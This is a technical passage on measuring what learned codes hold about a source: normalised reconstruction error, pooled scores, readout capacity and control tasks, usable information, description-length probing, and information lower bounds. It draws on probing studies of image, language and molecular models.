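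Xu and colleagues derive both the variance and entropy baselines from one definition, the lowest expected log loss that a given class of predictors can reach without the input. This loss equals the entropy if the class includes every possible predictor. If the class includes only normal distributions with a fixed spread, the loss equals the total variance, apart from a constant. Letting the mean of such a distribution depend linearly on the input lowers the loss by R² times the total variance.

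### One number for many components

Most targets have several components, and a common way to score them is to add up all the errors and divide by the sum of the variances. This can go badly wrong. Take a target with three components:

| Component | Variance | Error | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 102 | 12 | 0.12 |
| Average of the three r values | | | 0.70 |

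The readout recovers component A well and the other two components not at all, but its pooled score of 0.12 makes recovery look nearly complete. The pooled score is an average of the components' r values weighted by variance, and A accounts for 98% of the weight.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes a more extreme case. It studies sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a language model's internal activations from a small number of learned directions. In the middle layers of many language models, a few activation values are enormously larger than the rest, so a single direction can hold up to 99.9% of the variance. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the rebuilt activations explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, about 890 times the reported error.

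The size of the understatement follows from the weights. If the dominant direction has the share w₁ of the variance,

r_pooled = w₁ × r₁ + (1 − w₁) × r_rest.

When the dominant direction is rebuilt almost perfectly, the first term is negligible and r_rest is roughly r_pooled / (1 − w₁). Delisle and Tan found this approximation accurate to within 0.2% in all the models they measured. It is useful for checking published results because it needs only the pooled score and the variance share. It fails for the three-component example, where it gives a factor of 51 instead of the true 8.5, because most of the error is in A.

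Averaging the separate r values weights every component equally, but an average of 0.70 could also come from three components that are each 30% recovered. Wilmot and colleagues average over groups of sources, so an error of 0.5 on four shared sources might mean that all four are half recovered, or that two are fully recovered and two are lost. For the seven joint positions of the right arm, losing only the wrist would give an average error of 1/7, or about 0.14, not far from the 0.2 they report. Equal weights can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a component that is mostly sensor noise counts as much as one that matters.

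The separate scores also depend on the choice of axes. For heights and velocities the axes are given, but for a target such as an image patch they are largely arbitrary, and the directions of greatest variance are a reasonable choice. Even a careful pooled score can misrank two encoders by how much information they keep. Spiridonov and colleagues showed this with simulated patches for which they could calculate the mutual information exactly. In one layer of an image network, trained filters kept 206 bits and random filters kept 261. The trained filters also kept fewer bits in two later layers, yet at low noise they gave the better reconstruction there. They favoured the few directions with high variance, which dominate R², over the many with low variance, which all add to the information.

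### Activations that sit far from zero

The phrase "explained variance" does not always refer to variance. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, report how well a similar tool rebuilds language-model activations φ, using

EV = 1 − Σ‖φ − φ̂‖² / Σ‖φ‖².

The denominator is the squared length of the activations, measured from zero and not from their mean. They say so themselves: they keep the customary name, but the number is the fraction of the squared norm that the reconstruction recovers. The difference grows with the offset, because

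average of ‖φ‖² = total variance + ‖mean‖².

The cups' heights have mean 10 and variance 5, so their average squared height is 105. On this measure, a guesser who always answers 10 without seeing any codes "explains" 1 − 5/105 ≈ 95%. The short-or-tall readout scores 99%, while its R² is 0.8. Multiplying 1 − EV by the average squared length and dividing by the variance recovers r, which for this readout is 1/105 × 105/5 = 0.2.

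*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) describes such an offset in language-model activations, whose mean lies so far from zero that any two of them point in nearly the same direction whatever they encode. The EV above 0.7 that Cagnetta and Acevedo found at every layer is therefore hard to judge without knowing what the constant answer would have scored.

Cagnetta and Acevedo also had to deal with outliers, which had the opposite effect to those in Delisle and Tan's study. A few tokens (the word pieces a language model reads) have activations with ten to a hundred times the norm of the others, and the tool rebuilt them badly. These were fewer than one token in a thousand, but they would have dominated the error, and in some layers of one model they accounted for nearly all of it. They therefore excluded every token whose squared norm was more than 20 times the median. Outliers make the score too good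 if they are easy to rebuild and too bad if they are hard to rebuild, so it helps to report the score both with and without them.

A misplaced baseline can also affect a control. Spiridonov and colleagues trained their nonlinear readouts on shuffled targets, which should give an R² of 0 or less on new data. They got 0.107 on average, and 0.124 with the widest readout. They interpret this as memorisation, but memorising random pairings should make predictions for new patches worse, not better. They may have computed the variance around a single mean for all the numbers in a patch. If two components have means 0 and 2 and variance 1 each, their variance around the common mean is 2, and a readout that has learned only the two means gets an R² of 0.5. This wouldn't by itself explain why the wider readout scored higher. Whatever the cause, an R² of 0.12 from such a readout on real targets would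 not be evidence that the code retains any information.

### What to report

A paper that scores error against chance should first state which constant answer is the baseline, which data it was computed on, and its error in the original units, so that readers can convert the score back to a raw error. Chance is also the easiest baseline to beat, and codes from random encoders often beat it. A readout that generates text or pictures needs a baseline that includes the readout's own prior.

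A report should state what the training and test sets had in common. Spiridonov and colleagues, for instance, sometimes cut many patches from one image, and they kept all the patches from an image in the same set. A report should also give each component's score and variance alongside any pooled score, because a reader can compute the pooled score from these but can't recover them from the pooled score.

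The spread has at least two sources, the limited number of test examples and the randomness of training. Hawinkel and colleagues derived a formula for the standard error that accounts for the limited sample, and tested it on 62 rapeseed plants whose traits they predicted from the activity of 5,000 genes. For the width of a particular leaf, R² was 0.72, with a standard error of 0.07. For the number of branches, it was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.17, so the 95% interval ran from −0.22 to 0.44 and the genes may not have improved the prediction. The R² of 0.72 for that leaf width did not differ significantly from the 0.49 for a leaf width in maize. Shuffling the targets many times is a common alternative, but it yields only a p-value, and the R² that corresponds to "no effect" in that test is an unknown number below 0.

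Repeated training runs show the rest of the spread. A sufficient report for the cups might read: "For height, r = 0.21 on 100 test cups, with a range of 0.19 to 0.24 over five encoders, each with a new readout. The baseline, the mean height of 400 other cups, has an error of 5.1 cm² on the same test cups."

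## Choosing how powerful the readout may be

The r of 0.21 in this example was obtained with one particular readout. On the same codes, a simpler network might have scored 0.6 and a larger one 0.15. Interpreting the number therefore requires knowing the readout's capacity, which is how complicated a function it could learn.

Suppose an encoder stores whether a cup is tall or short in two components, a and b, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signs are equal for tall cups and opposite for short ones. A linear readout can't tell tall cups from short ones with this code, because a and b are each +1 for half of the tall cups and half of the short ones. Its best answer is 10 for every cup, so r = 1. A readout with a hidden layer can compute the product ab (two ReLU units are enough, since ab = |a + b| − 1) and answer 10 + 2ab, which gives r = 0.2. Someone who tried only the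 linear readout would report that the encoder had discarded height.

A deep readout might be able to compute a cup's height from the raw photograph, so its success with the code doesn't show that the encoder did any of that computation. A readout with many weights can also memorise its training examples.

### The case for simple readouts

Alain and Bengio chose linear readouts partly because the image classifiers they studied end in a linear classifier. The accuracy of a linear readout on an earlier layer therefore indicates how close that layer's output is to the form the final classifier needs. Fitting a linear readout is also a convex problem, so a poor score can't result from training getting stuck in a false minimum. Alain and Bengio also warn that very large networks can fit random labels, and that a readout that did so would give meaningless measurements.

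Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this danger. They studied ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. From this vector, a readout had to name the word's part of speech, choosing among 45 tags. For comparison they built a *control task*. They drew a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary, and the word kept this tag in every sentence, so that "cup" might always count as an adverb. Grammatical information in the vectors can't help with such labels. The readout has to recognise the word and remember its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*:

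| Readout | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. Ten hidden units do just as well on the real tags, so most of the 1,000 were unnecessary. Smaller hidden layers, weight decay and fewer training sentences all helped restrain the readout. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, didn't help here, although it was the most popular way to restrain readouts.

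On a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, the counterpart of a linear readout for pairs of words reached 89.0%, while a readout with two hidden layers reached 93.9%. Hewitt and Liang accept that the simpler readout cannot extract some information about sentence structure.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapting them to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses readouts to predict, from a state in a language model's written chain of reasoning, whether patching that state into another run will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a readout could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 readouts scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones,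 by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### The case for the strongest readout

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that one should always use the best readout available, however complicated it is. If the aim is to find how much information z contains about x, a readout's expected log loss on new data gives a lower bound:

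I(x; z) ≥ H(x) − (log loss of the readout).

The gap between the two sides is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the readout's probabilities are from the true probabilities given the code. It is never negative, so a poor readout makes the estimate too low and a better one brings it closer to the true value. For the code with components a and b, the linear readout gives a bound of 0 bits and the readout with a hidden layer gives the correct value of 1 bit, so choosing the linear readout for its selectivity would give the worse estimate.

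In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), Zhu and Rudzicz start from the same decomposition, in which the log loss is the entropy of the labels, minus the mutual information between the labels and the code, plus the readout's own shortfall. An experimenter sees only the total, and so can't tell whether a high loss comes from information missing from the code or from the readout's shortfall. Zhu and Rudzicz recommend comparing with a randomised control, and show that randomising the targets and randomising the codes are equivalent for this purpose.

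Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task. Its best possible solution is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is unknown. Preferring selective readouts therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its prompt-based readout got 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective readout in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that the code can't contain the random tags. Each word always gets the same random tag, so a code that identifies the word also determines its tag. A high score on random tags may therefore reflect an informative code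 as much as a powerful readout.

Hewitt and Liang use this dependence on the code when they compare two layers of ELMo. A linear readout was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, and that readouts use this to predict its part of speech. This is plausible, but it would mean that selectivity depends on the code as well as the readout.

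The strongest-readout approach also has a weakness, because with limited data even a careful search can miss information that is certainly there. Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show this. They compared BERT, a language model whose vectors depend on context, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. Since BERT's vector identifies the word, it can't contain less about the part of speech than the word alone does. For each estimate they trained 50 readouts of various sizes and kept the best, yet BERT did no better than fastText in six of eleven languages. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about the part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText, so the best BERT readout must have missed at least 0.13 bits of the available information, apart from sampling error.

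They also point out that a network which gives every sentence a different vector loses no information about the sentence. A perfect readout would then reveal facts about the language, not the network. They conclude that the field needs a rigorous definition of *ease of extraction*, but leave that definition to others.

### What a strong readout can fake

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) still describes the preference for simple readouts as disputed, and distinguishes information content from ease of extraction. Much of the dispute goes away once the claim is clear. A strong readout can be used to show that the code *contains* height, because the data-processing inequality ensures that it can't predict height on new cups unless the code carries information about it. Showing that height is in a *convenient form* requires a simple readout, since a strong one could succeed even if height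 were hard to extract.

Memorisation can produce a false success only if something from the training set recurs in the test set. This happens in part-of-speech tagging, where most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. Hewitt and Liang note that the highest possible score on a control task is the share of test words that occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. When every test example has freshly drawn sources, as in the artificial data of Wilmot and colleagues, nothing recurs, so the highest possible score is chance and memorising can only make the readout worse. Consecutive video frames are closer to part-of-speech tagging, since a test frame may be almost identical to a training frame.

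A study of molecules shows how easily the two claims get mixed up. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, Steier (2026) wanted to measure what models' codes contain about the arrangement of atoms, apart from which elements are present, and so subtracted from each code everything that a linear function of the composition could predict. As a check, Steier then used readouts to predict the average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone. Linear readouts had practically no success, but gradient-boosted trees, a nonlinear method that combines many small decision trees, reached an R² between 0.68 and 0.95. Steier calls these scores inflated and recommends linear readouts for such data.

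The trees predicted the mass of molecules they had not trained on, so information about composition must have been present after the subtraction. The linear readouts could not predict it because average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the element fractions, which is exactly the kind of signal the subtraction removes. It is less clear that the information came from the original code, since the subtraction uses each molecule's true composition and could have put some of it back. Steier's linear scores remain valid as a measure of what a linear readout can recover.

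### Usable information

Xu and colleagues turn the choice of readout into part of the definition. Let V be a class of predictors, such as all linear ones. Each predictor f states a probability distribution for x, with or without seeing the code. Then

H_V(x | z) = lowest expected value of −log f(x | z) for any f in V,

H_V(x) = the same without the code,

I_V(z → x) = H_V(x) − H_V(x | z).

The last quantity is the usable information, or V-information, which equals the mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. For the code with components a and b, the usable information about "tall" is 0 bits if V contains only linear predictors and 1 bit if V also contains predictors with a small hidden layer.

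Like Baker and colleagues, they use encryption as an example. A message and its encrypted version have the same mutual information with any fact about the message, but if V consists of ordinary language-processing programs, the encrypted text contains almost no usable information. Decrypting it creates usable information without adding mutual information. Likewise, in the cup code, an extra layer that appends ab as a third component raises the linearly usable information from 0 to 1 bit but adds no mutual information. This explains how Alain and Bengio's linear readouts could become more accurate with depth.

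The link to R² mentioned earlier, for linear readouts that predict a normal distribution with a fixed spread, follows from this definition. If the variance is ½ in every direction, the negative logarithm of the predicted density is

‖x − x̂‖² + constant,

and the constants cancel in the difference, leaving

I_V(z → x) = total variance − mean squared error = R² × total variance.

This number is a poor substitute for a count of bits. If a code stores "short" or "tall" as a single number, the formula gives 0.8 × 5 = 4 nats, while the mutual information is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. The usable information is larger because a variance of ½ is far too narrow for guesses made without the code, so those guesses are penalized heavily for overconfidence. Measuring height in millimetres would raise the result to 400 nats. The formula can rank codes by how well linear readouts recover the same target, but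 R² does so without depending on the unit.

Xu and colleagues also prove that, if the log loss is bounded, there is a limit on how far an estimate from N examples can be from the truth. The limit has one term that grows with the flexibility of V and another that depends on the desired confidence. Both typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the limit takes four times as many examples. A more flexible class also needs more examples to reach the same limit, which is a drawback of following the advice of Pimentel and colleagues.

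### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the effort of extraction without choosing one readout size in advance. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the codes, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good readout shortens the message, since a label it gives a probability of 0.9 takes only 0.15 bits to send. But Bob doesn't have the trained readout, so the bits needed to convey it count too.

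In the *online code*, Alice sends a small first block of t₁ labels without any readout, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same readout on this block and use its probabilities to encode the next block, retrain on everything so far, and continue. The total length is

t₁ × log₂ K − Σ log₂ (probability of each later label, given the readout trained on all earlier blocks).

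Voita and Titov end the blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on up to 100%. If a simple rule connects codes and labels, the readout learns it early and most labels take few bits to encode. The *variational code* instead directly counts the bits needed to describe the readout's weights, with fewer bits for weights that don't need to be precise. Training the readout to minimize the total code length also removes unnecessary units.

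They applied both codes to the ELMo test with real and random tags, using two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random (%) | Online code, real / random (kilobits) | Variational code, real / random (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

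At layer 1, the accuracies differed by less than six points, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits to encode as the real ones. At layer 0, the readout was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags still took more bits, showing that they were harder to learn. In ten versions of the readout, accuracy at layer 0 ranked the two tasks wrongly eight times and description length never did. After pruning, the layer 1 readout also kept fewer units for the real tags, with 55 and 35 in its two hidden layers compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags.

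A long description length can mean that the information is missing or that it is hard to extract, so researchers should report the final log loss with it. The online code length minus the log loss of the readout trained on all the data estimates the extra bits needed to learn the readout. For a continuous source such as height, the result also depends on the probability distribution chosen around the prediction.

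### Loss-capacity curves

A more direct approach is to train readouts of increasing capacity on the same frozen code and plot their test loss against capacity. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) do this in *DCI-ES*, a set of measures for learned codes. Their smallest readout is linear. The others have two hidden layers, each with 2 to 512 times as many units as there are sources. They measure capacity as the logarithm of the number of parameters beyond those of the linear readout.

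They summarise the curve with two numbers. *Informativeness* is 1 minus the lowest loss at any capacity. *Explicitness* measures how little capacity it takes to get there:

E = 1 − A / [½ × (κ_T − κ₁) × (ℓ_b − ℓ*)].

Here A is the area between the curve and its own lowest loss, up to the capacity at which the curve reaches that loss. ℓ_b is a baseline loss, such as the loss from always guessing the mean, and ℓ* is the best possible loss, usually 0. The denominator is the area under a straight line from the baseline down to the best loss.

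Suppose readouts with capacities 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have losses of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, with a baseline of 1. Informativeness is 0.9. The area between the loss curve and 0.1 is 0.35 from capacity 0 to 1 and 0.10 from capacity 1 to 2, so A = 0.45. The denominator is ½ × 4 × 1 = 2, so E = 1 − 0.45 / 2 ≈ 0.78.

Eastwood and colleagues tested autoencoders of various widths on about a million photographs of a robot arm. Seven known factors varied in the pictures, among them the colour of the object in its grip and two angles of the arm:

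| Bottleneck width | Informativeness | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

Between widths 5 and 10, the code gains information but becomes no easier to use. Between 10 and 100, it gains almost no information, but its explicitness rises from 0.72 to 0.90. At width 10, a linear readout would therefore make the code appear to have lost information, while a larger readout shows that this apparent loss is mostly due to an inconvenient format.

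Explicitness can't be interpreted on its own, because it doesn't measure how much a code holds. An empty code has the baseline loss at every capacity, so A = 0 and E = 1, a perfect score. This helps explain how the width-5 code can score slightly higher than the width-7 code while holding less.

A linear readout also has more capacity when the code is wider, a difficulty for comparing widths that Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge. For one target, it has 11 adjustable numbers at width 10 and 501 at width 500. Raw pixels scored higher on explicitness (0.82) than the ten-component code of a variational autoencoder (0.71), although both had an informativeness of 0.99. In a width sweep like that of Wilmot and colleagues, some of the improvement at large widths could therefore come from the larger readout.

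The type of readout also matters. When Eastwood and colleagues mixed the true factors linearly, explicitness was 1.0 with neural networks but 0.72 with random forests, which split the data on one component at a time. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes that a class of readouts should remain the same class when the code's coordinates are rotated, stretched or shifted. Linear and quadratic functions meet this criterion, but trees of limited depth do not.

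Across 30 codes, explicitness had a correlation of 0.96 with the performance of linear readouts on 14 further tasks. A high correlation is partly expected, because the tasks were weighted sums and thresholds of the same factors, and the linear readout is the first point on the curve from which explicitness is computed.

### Widening the readout in convolutional networks

In their study of image networks, Spiridonov and colleagues tested readout width using criteria fixed in advance. A convolutional layer applies the same filters to each small patch of its input. For each layer, they took one patch from each of 40,000 training images and 8,000 validation images, used the layer's output at that position as the code, and trained a readout to rebuild the patch. The readout stays small because its size depends on the patch, not the whole image.

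Their main readout is linear, and they calculate its best weights exactly, without iterative training. The larger ones add a hidden layer:

x̂ = Wz + b + W₂ σ(W₁z + b₁) + b₂,

where σ is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The hidden layer has 1, 4 or 16 times as many units as the code has components. Training starts from the best linear solution with W₂ and b₂ at zero, so every larger readout begins exactly where the linear one ends. This is a good design, because a larger network that starts from random weights may do worse than a linear one merely because its training went badly.

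The test covered four layers in each of five networks, with three encoders per layer (the trained one, a random one and one trained for reconstruction), making 60 cases. The first requirement was that R² change by less than 0.01 between the 4× and 16× readouts in at least 80% of cases, but only 63% passed. In 39 cases, the layer really compresses, meaning that the patches vary in at least as many important directions as the code has components. Only 44% of these cases passed, while all 21 others did. For the compressing layers, even the widest readout therefore gives only a lower bound on what could be recovered from the code.

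They also required that readouts trained on shuffled targets should score an R² below 0.1 in at least 90% of cases, and only 58% passed. They describe this score only as the R² on held-out data. If it is above zero because of a common mean for all components, the possible cause mentioned earlier, a constant answer scores some value b instead of 0, and every other R² from the same program is too high as well. The corrected value would be

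1 − (1 − R²) / (1 − b).

With b = 0.107, the average for the 4× readout, a reported R² of 0.40 becomes 0.33. The correction is the same for all encoders that receive the same patches, so it would enlarge the differences between them by about 12% without changing their sign. Scoring the mean patch with the same program would show whether this is the cause. Until then, the failed check doesn't establish that the readouts memorised anything.

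The study mainly compares trained and random encoders, so their ranking matters more than the exact values. The ranking was the same with the linear and the widest readout in 18 of 20 layers. The difference between the encoders typically changed by 0.010 from one readout to the other, and at most by 0.061, so Spiridonov and colleagues treat effects below about 0.01 as within the uncertainty from the choice of readout.

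Rankings were also stable in *GENEB* (2026), which compared models for DNA sequences. Replacing linear readouts with readouts that had a hidden layer of 256 units raised the score, where 1 is perfect, by an average of 0.011 across 143 combinations of model and task. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) examined an image model's code that gave a much higher normalised error for intense events than for moderate ones. The gap remained with two stronger kinds of readout, so an overly weak readout is an unlikely cause. These are useful precedents, but the cup code with components a and b shows why each new code needs its own check.

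### A procedure

1. Decide on the claim. To show that a code contains a source, use the strongest readout the data can support. To show that the next part of the system could easily use it, choose a readout of the kind that part could implement, often a linear one.

2. Fit the linear readout exactly, then add hidden layers of increasing width, starting from the linear solution. Continue until r on the validation set changes by less than 0.01 over two successive fourfold increases. Select the readout on the validation set and score it once on the test set. If the curve is still falling at the largest affordable size, report the final r as an upper limit on the loss.

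3. Repeat the last step with half of the training examples. If the error is clearly higher, the readout is short of data, and a larger one may get worse even though the code contains more.

4. Give the readout a target that is certainly in the code, such as the product of two of its components. If the readout fails on this, its failure on a real source means little.

5. Shuffle the targets among the training examples, retrain and score on unshuffled test data. The score should be no better than the constant answer. If identities recur, as words do, assign random labels per identity or keep each identity in only one of the two sets. For a significance test, the readout has to be trained again for every shuffle. In simulations without any real effect, Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, found that resampling the items for one fixed readout gave false alarms up to 9% of the time, against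 2% when each shuffle had its own readout.

6. When comparing encoders or bottleneck widths, use the same series of readouts for all of them and compare the whole curves. If two curves cross, the ranking depends on the reader, and the report should say at which capacity it changes.

The published result should include the r for the linear readout and for the best one, the sizes in between, the number of training examples and the training settings. For the code with components a and b, the result would be "r = 1.00 linear, 0.20 with two hidden units", which shows both what the encoder kept and in what form.

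## Converting reconstruction error into an amount of information

An r of 0.20 is a share of variance, which, unlike a number of bits, cannot be added up over several sources or compared with the size of a file. If the source follows a normal distribution, a measured r gives the minimum number of bits that the code must hold.

### A minimum number of bits

Suppose x is normally distributed with variance σ², and a readout predicts x̂ from the code with mean squared error D, so that r = D/σ². For continuous quantities, differential entropy h takes the place of H. It is the average of −log₂ of the probability density, and for a normal distribution it equals ½ log₂(2πeσ²). It depends on the unit of measurement, but the unit cancels when one differential entropy is subtracted from another. Then

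I(x; z) = h(x) − h(x | z)

= h(x) − h(x − x̂ | z)

≥ h(x) − h(x − x̂)

≥ ½ log₂(2πeσ²) − ½ log₂(2πeD) = ½ log₂(1/r).

The first line is the definition of mutual information. The second follows because the prediction x̂ is a fixed number once the code is known, and subtracting a fixed number does not change the entropy. The first inequality holds because ignoring the code can only increase the entropy of the error x − x̂. The last step holds because the normal distribution has the largest entropy of all distributions with mean square D.

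| Normalised error r | Information about the source, at least |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.16 bits |
| 0.7 | 0.26 bits |
| 0.2 | 1.16 bits |
| 0.05 | 2.16 bits |

The derivation requires the source to be normally distributed but assumes nothing about the encoder, the shape of the code or the distribution of the errors. A poor readout only makes the minimum too low. Each further bit requires the error to fall to a quarter of its previous value, so raising R² from 0.80 to 0.95 adds a whole bit, while raising it from 0 to 0.30 adds about a quarter of a bit. Because r is estimated from a finite test set, using the upper end of its confidence interval gives a more cautious minimum.

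The inequality also implies that if a code holds I bits about x, no readout can get the error below σ² × 2^(−2I), so with one bit the error is at least a quarter of the variance. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) uses the inequality this way to protect data. It starts from a cap on the information that can leak about one record and derives a minimum error for anyone trying to reconstruct that record's features, even if they have all the other records.

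### Sources that are not normal

The short-or-tall code for the four cups had r = 0.2, which the formula turns into 1.16 bits. The code holds exactly 1 bit. The formula fails here because the four heights are not normally distributed. For a general source the last step gives

I(x; z) ≥ h(x) − ½ log₂(2πeD) = ½ log₂(1/r) − J,

where J is the amount by which the entropy of x falls short of that of a normal distribution with the same variance. J is never negative, so using the simple formula for another distribution claims too much.

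For a uniform distribution, J is 0.25 bits, which matters for weak results. In the robot experiment of Wilmot and colleagues, the simulator drew the target positions of the joints uniformly. If the recorded positions were uniform too, an error of 0.7 for a joint of the left arm would prove only 0.003 bits of information instead of 0.26. The code must still contain some information about the joint, because otherwise no readout could do better than a constant answer, but the bound is too loose to show how much. The bound can even be negative. *ML-PWS* (2025) estimates the information between two experimental time series using a bound that can also be negative, and interprets a negative value as a sign that the model's mismatch exceeds the true information, not that there is no information.

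When x has only a few separate values, h(x) is minus infinity and the bound is useless. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* gets round this with dither, a small random number added to the target and independent of everything else. For the cups, we can add a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 to each height. The heights are then spread evenly from 6 to 14 centimetres, with an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the readout's error grows from 1 to 1⅓. The bound becomes

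3 − ½ log₂(2πe × 4/3) = 0.75 bits,

which is safely below the true value of 1. Nobody has to retrain the readout for this, because the dither appears only in the calculation.

### Adding bits over several sources

For two sources, the information splits into

I(x₁, x₂; z) = I(x₁; z) + I(x₂; z | x₁).

If the sources are independent, knowing x₁ cannot make the code less informative about x₂. I(x₂; z | x₁) is therefore at least I(x₂; z), and the lower bounds for the two sources can be added to give a lower bound for the pair. In the artificial test of Wilmot and colleagues, the readouts recovered the eight exclusive sources with an error of about 0.8 after cross-modality prediction. This corresponds to 0.16 bits per source, so at least 1.3 bits in total passed through a stage that was meant to remove all information about these sources.

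The lower bound on bits still holds when the error, here 0.8, is an average over sources. Because of the shape of the logarithm, unequal errors always require more bits than equal errors with the same average. An average error of 0.5 on four sources implies at least 2 bits. If two of the sources had an error of 0.01 and the other two 0.99, the minimum would be 6.7 bits.

When the sources are dependent, the sum can count the same information twice. A robot's joint angles determine the position of its end effector, so a code that stores the angles also stores the position, and adding the bits for both would inflate the total.

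### A perfect readout with an error of 1

A high error does not prove that information is absent. Readouts that were too simple had a high error on the cup code with components a and b, even though the information was there. For some other codes, no readout is powerful enough to recover the information, however large it is.

Let x be standard normal and let the code be its absolute value, z = |x|. If z is 1.3, x is equally likely to be 1.3 or −1.3. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two, which is 0. The same holds for every other value of z, so the best possible readout always outputs 0 and r is exactly 1. Yet the code determines everything about x except its sign. If we record x to two decimal places, its entropy is about 8.7 bits, and the code supplies 7.7 of them.

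A researcher who suspects such a case can train the readout to predict x² instead, which it will recover perfectly. This works only if the researcher has guessed which function of the source the code kept.

### Readouts that predict a distribution

A more general remedy is to have the readout output a probability distribution for x and to score it by its log loss. Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019) did this for images in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*. Their lower bound on the information is the entropy of the target minus the log loss on new data, which Pimentel and colleagues later used for word labels. In the example with z = |x|, a readout can place half of its probability on +z and half on −z. Its log loss for x to two decimal places is then 1 bit, so the bound equals the full 7.7 bits.

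A squared-error readout is the special case in which the readout can output only normal distributions with a fixed spread s. *Escaping Local Views* (2026), which extracts concepts from the observations of cooperating AI agents, uses this to maximise the information bound by minimising the squared error. The number of bits still depends on s. If s² equals the readout's own error D, the bound is again ½ log₂(1/r). For a standard normal source with r = 0.2, this gives 1.16 bits, whereas fixing s² at 1 gives only 0.58 bits.

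The flexibility the predicted distribution needs depends on the code. For z = |x|, a normal distribution with fixed spread gives a lower bound of 0 bits. If the readout can also adjust the spread to z, it can predict 0 with a spread of 1.3 when z = 1.3, and the bound rises to 0.92 bits. Capturing the remaining information requires a distribution with two peaks.

Nash and colleagues wanted to recover whole images from the layers of image classifiers, so they needed much more flexible distributions. For each layer, they trained a separate PixelCNN++, a network that predicts each pixel of an image from the code and the pixels before it. Several samples from such a readout show which images are compatible with a code, whereas a squared-error readout shows only their blurred average. For small photographs, the samples from the third of four layers varied a good deal but kept the colours. For handwritten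 digits, even the final class scores preserved the style and slant of the writing, although the classifier needed only to identify the digit.

Nash and colleagues did not know the entropy of natural images, so they reported the log loss alone. This is enough to compare layers, because the entropy is the same for every layer and cancels. But each score gives only a lower bound on the information, and *When Branch-Local Shunting Helps* (2026), a study of simulated nerve cells, points out that the difference between two lower bounds is not a lower bound on the difference and may have the wrong sign. Nash and colleagues found that the information about the input rose and then fell as the classifier trained, but the fall could also mean that the codes became harder to decode. For a decline from one layer to the next, the data-processing inequality at least guarantees that the information cannot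 have increased.

When the distribution of the source is known, its entropy is known too, so the bound is an absolute number of bits. *GILBO* (Alemi and Fischer, 2018) measured image generators, which turn a list of 64 random numbers into a picture. The readout took the picture as input and predicted a distribution for each of the 64 numbers. For three generators of faces, it gave lower bounds of 41, 70 and 104 nats (59, 101 and 150 bits). When the readout was retrained 128 times for each generator, the measurement error stayed below 2%. Replacing the readout with a slow search for the numbers behind each picture gave 87, 111 and 155 nats. The generators ranked in the same order, but the readout had missed more than half of the information for the first one, even though its value of 41 nats was very reproducible.

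### Error and information can rank codes differently

For example, suppose a target has two independent, normally distributed components with variances 99 and 1. Two codes each store both components with added normal noise, so ½ log₂(1/r) is the exact information rather than just a lower bound.

| | Error on the large component | Error on the small component | Pooled r | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
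| Code A | 10% | 100% | 0.11 | 1.7 bits |
| Code B | 20% | 1% | 0.20 | 4.5 bits |

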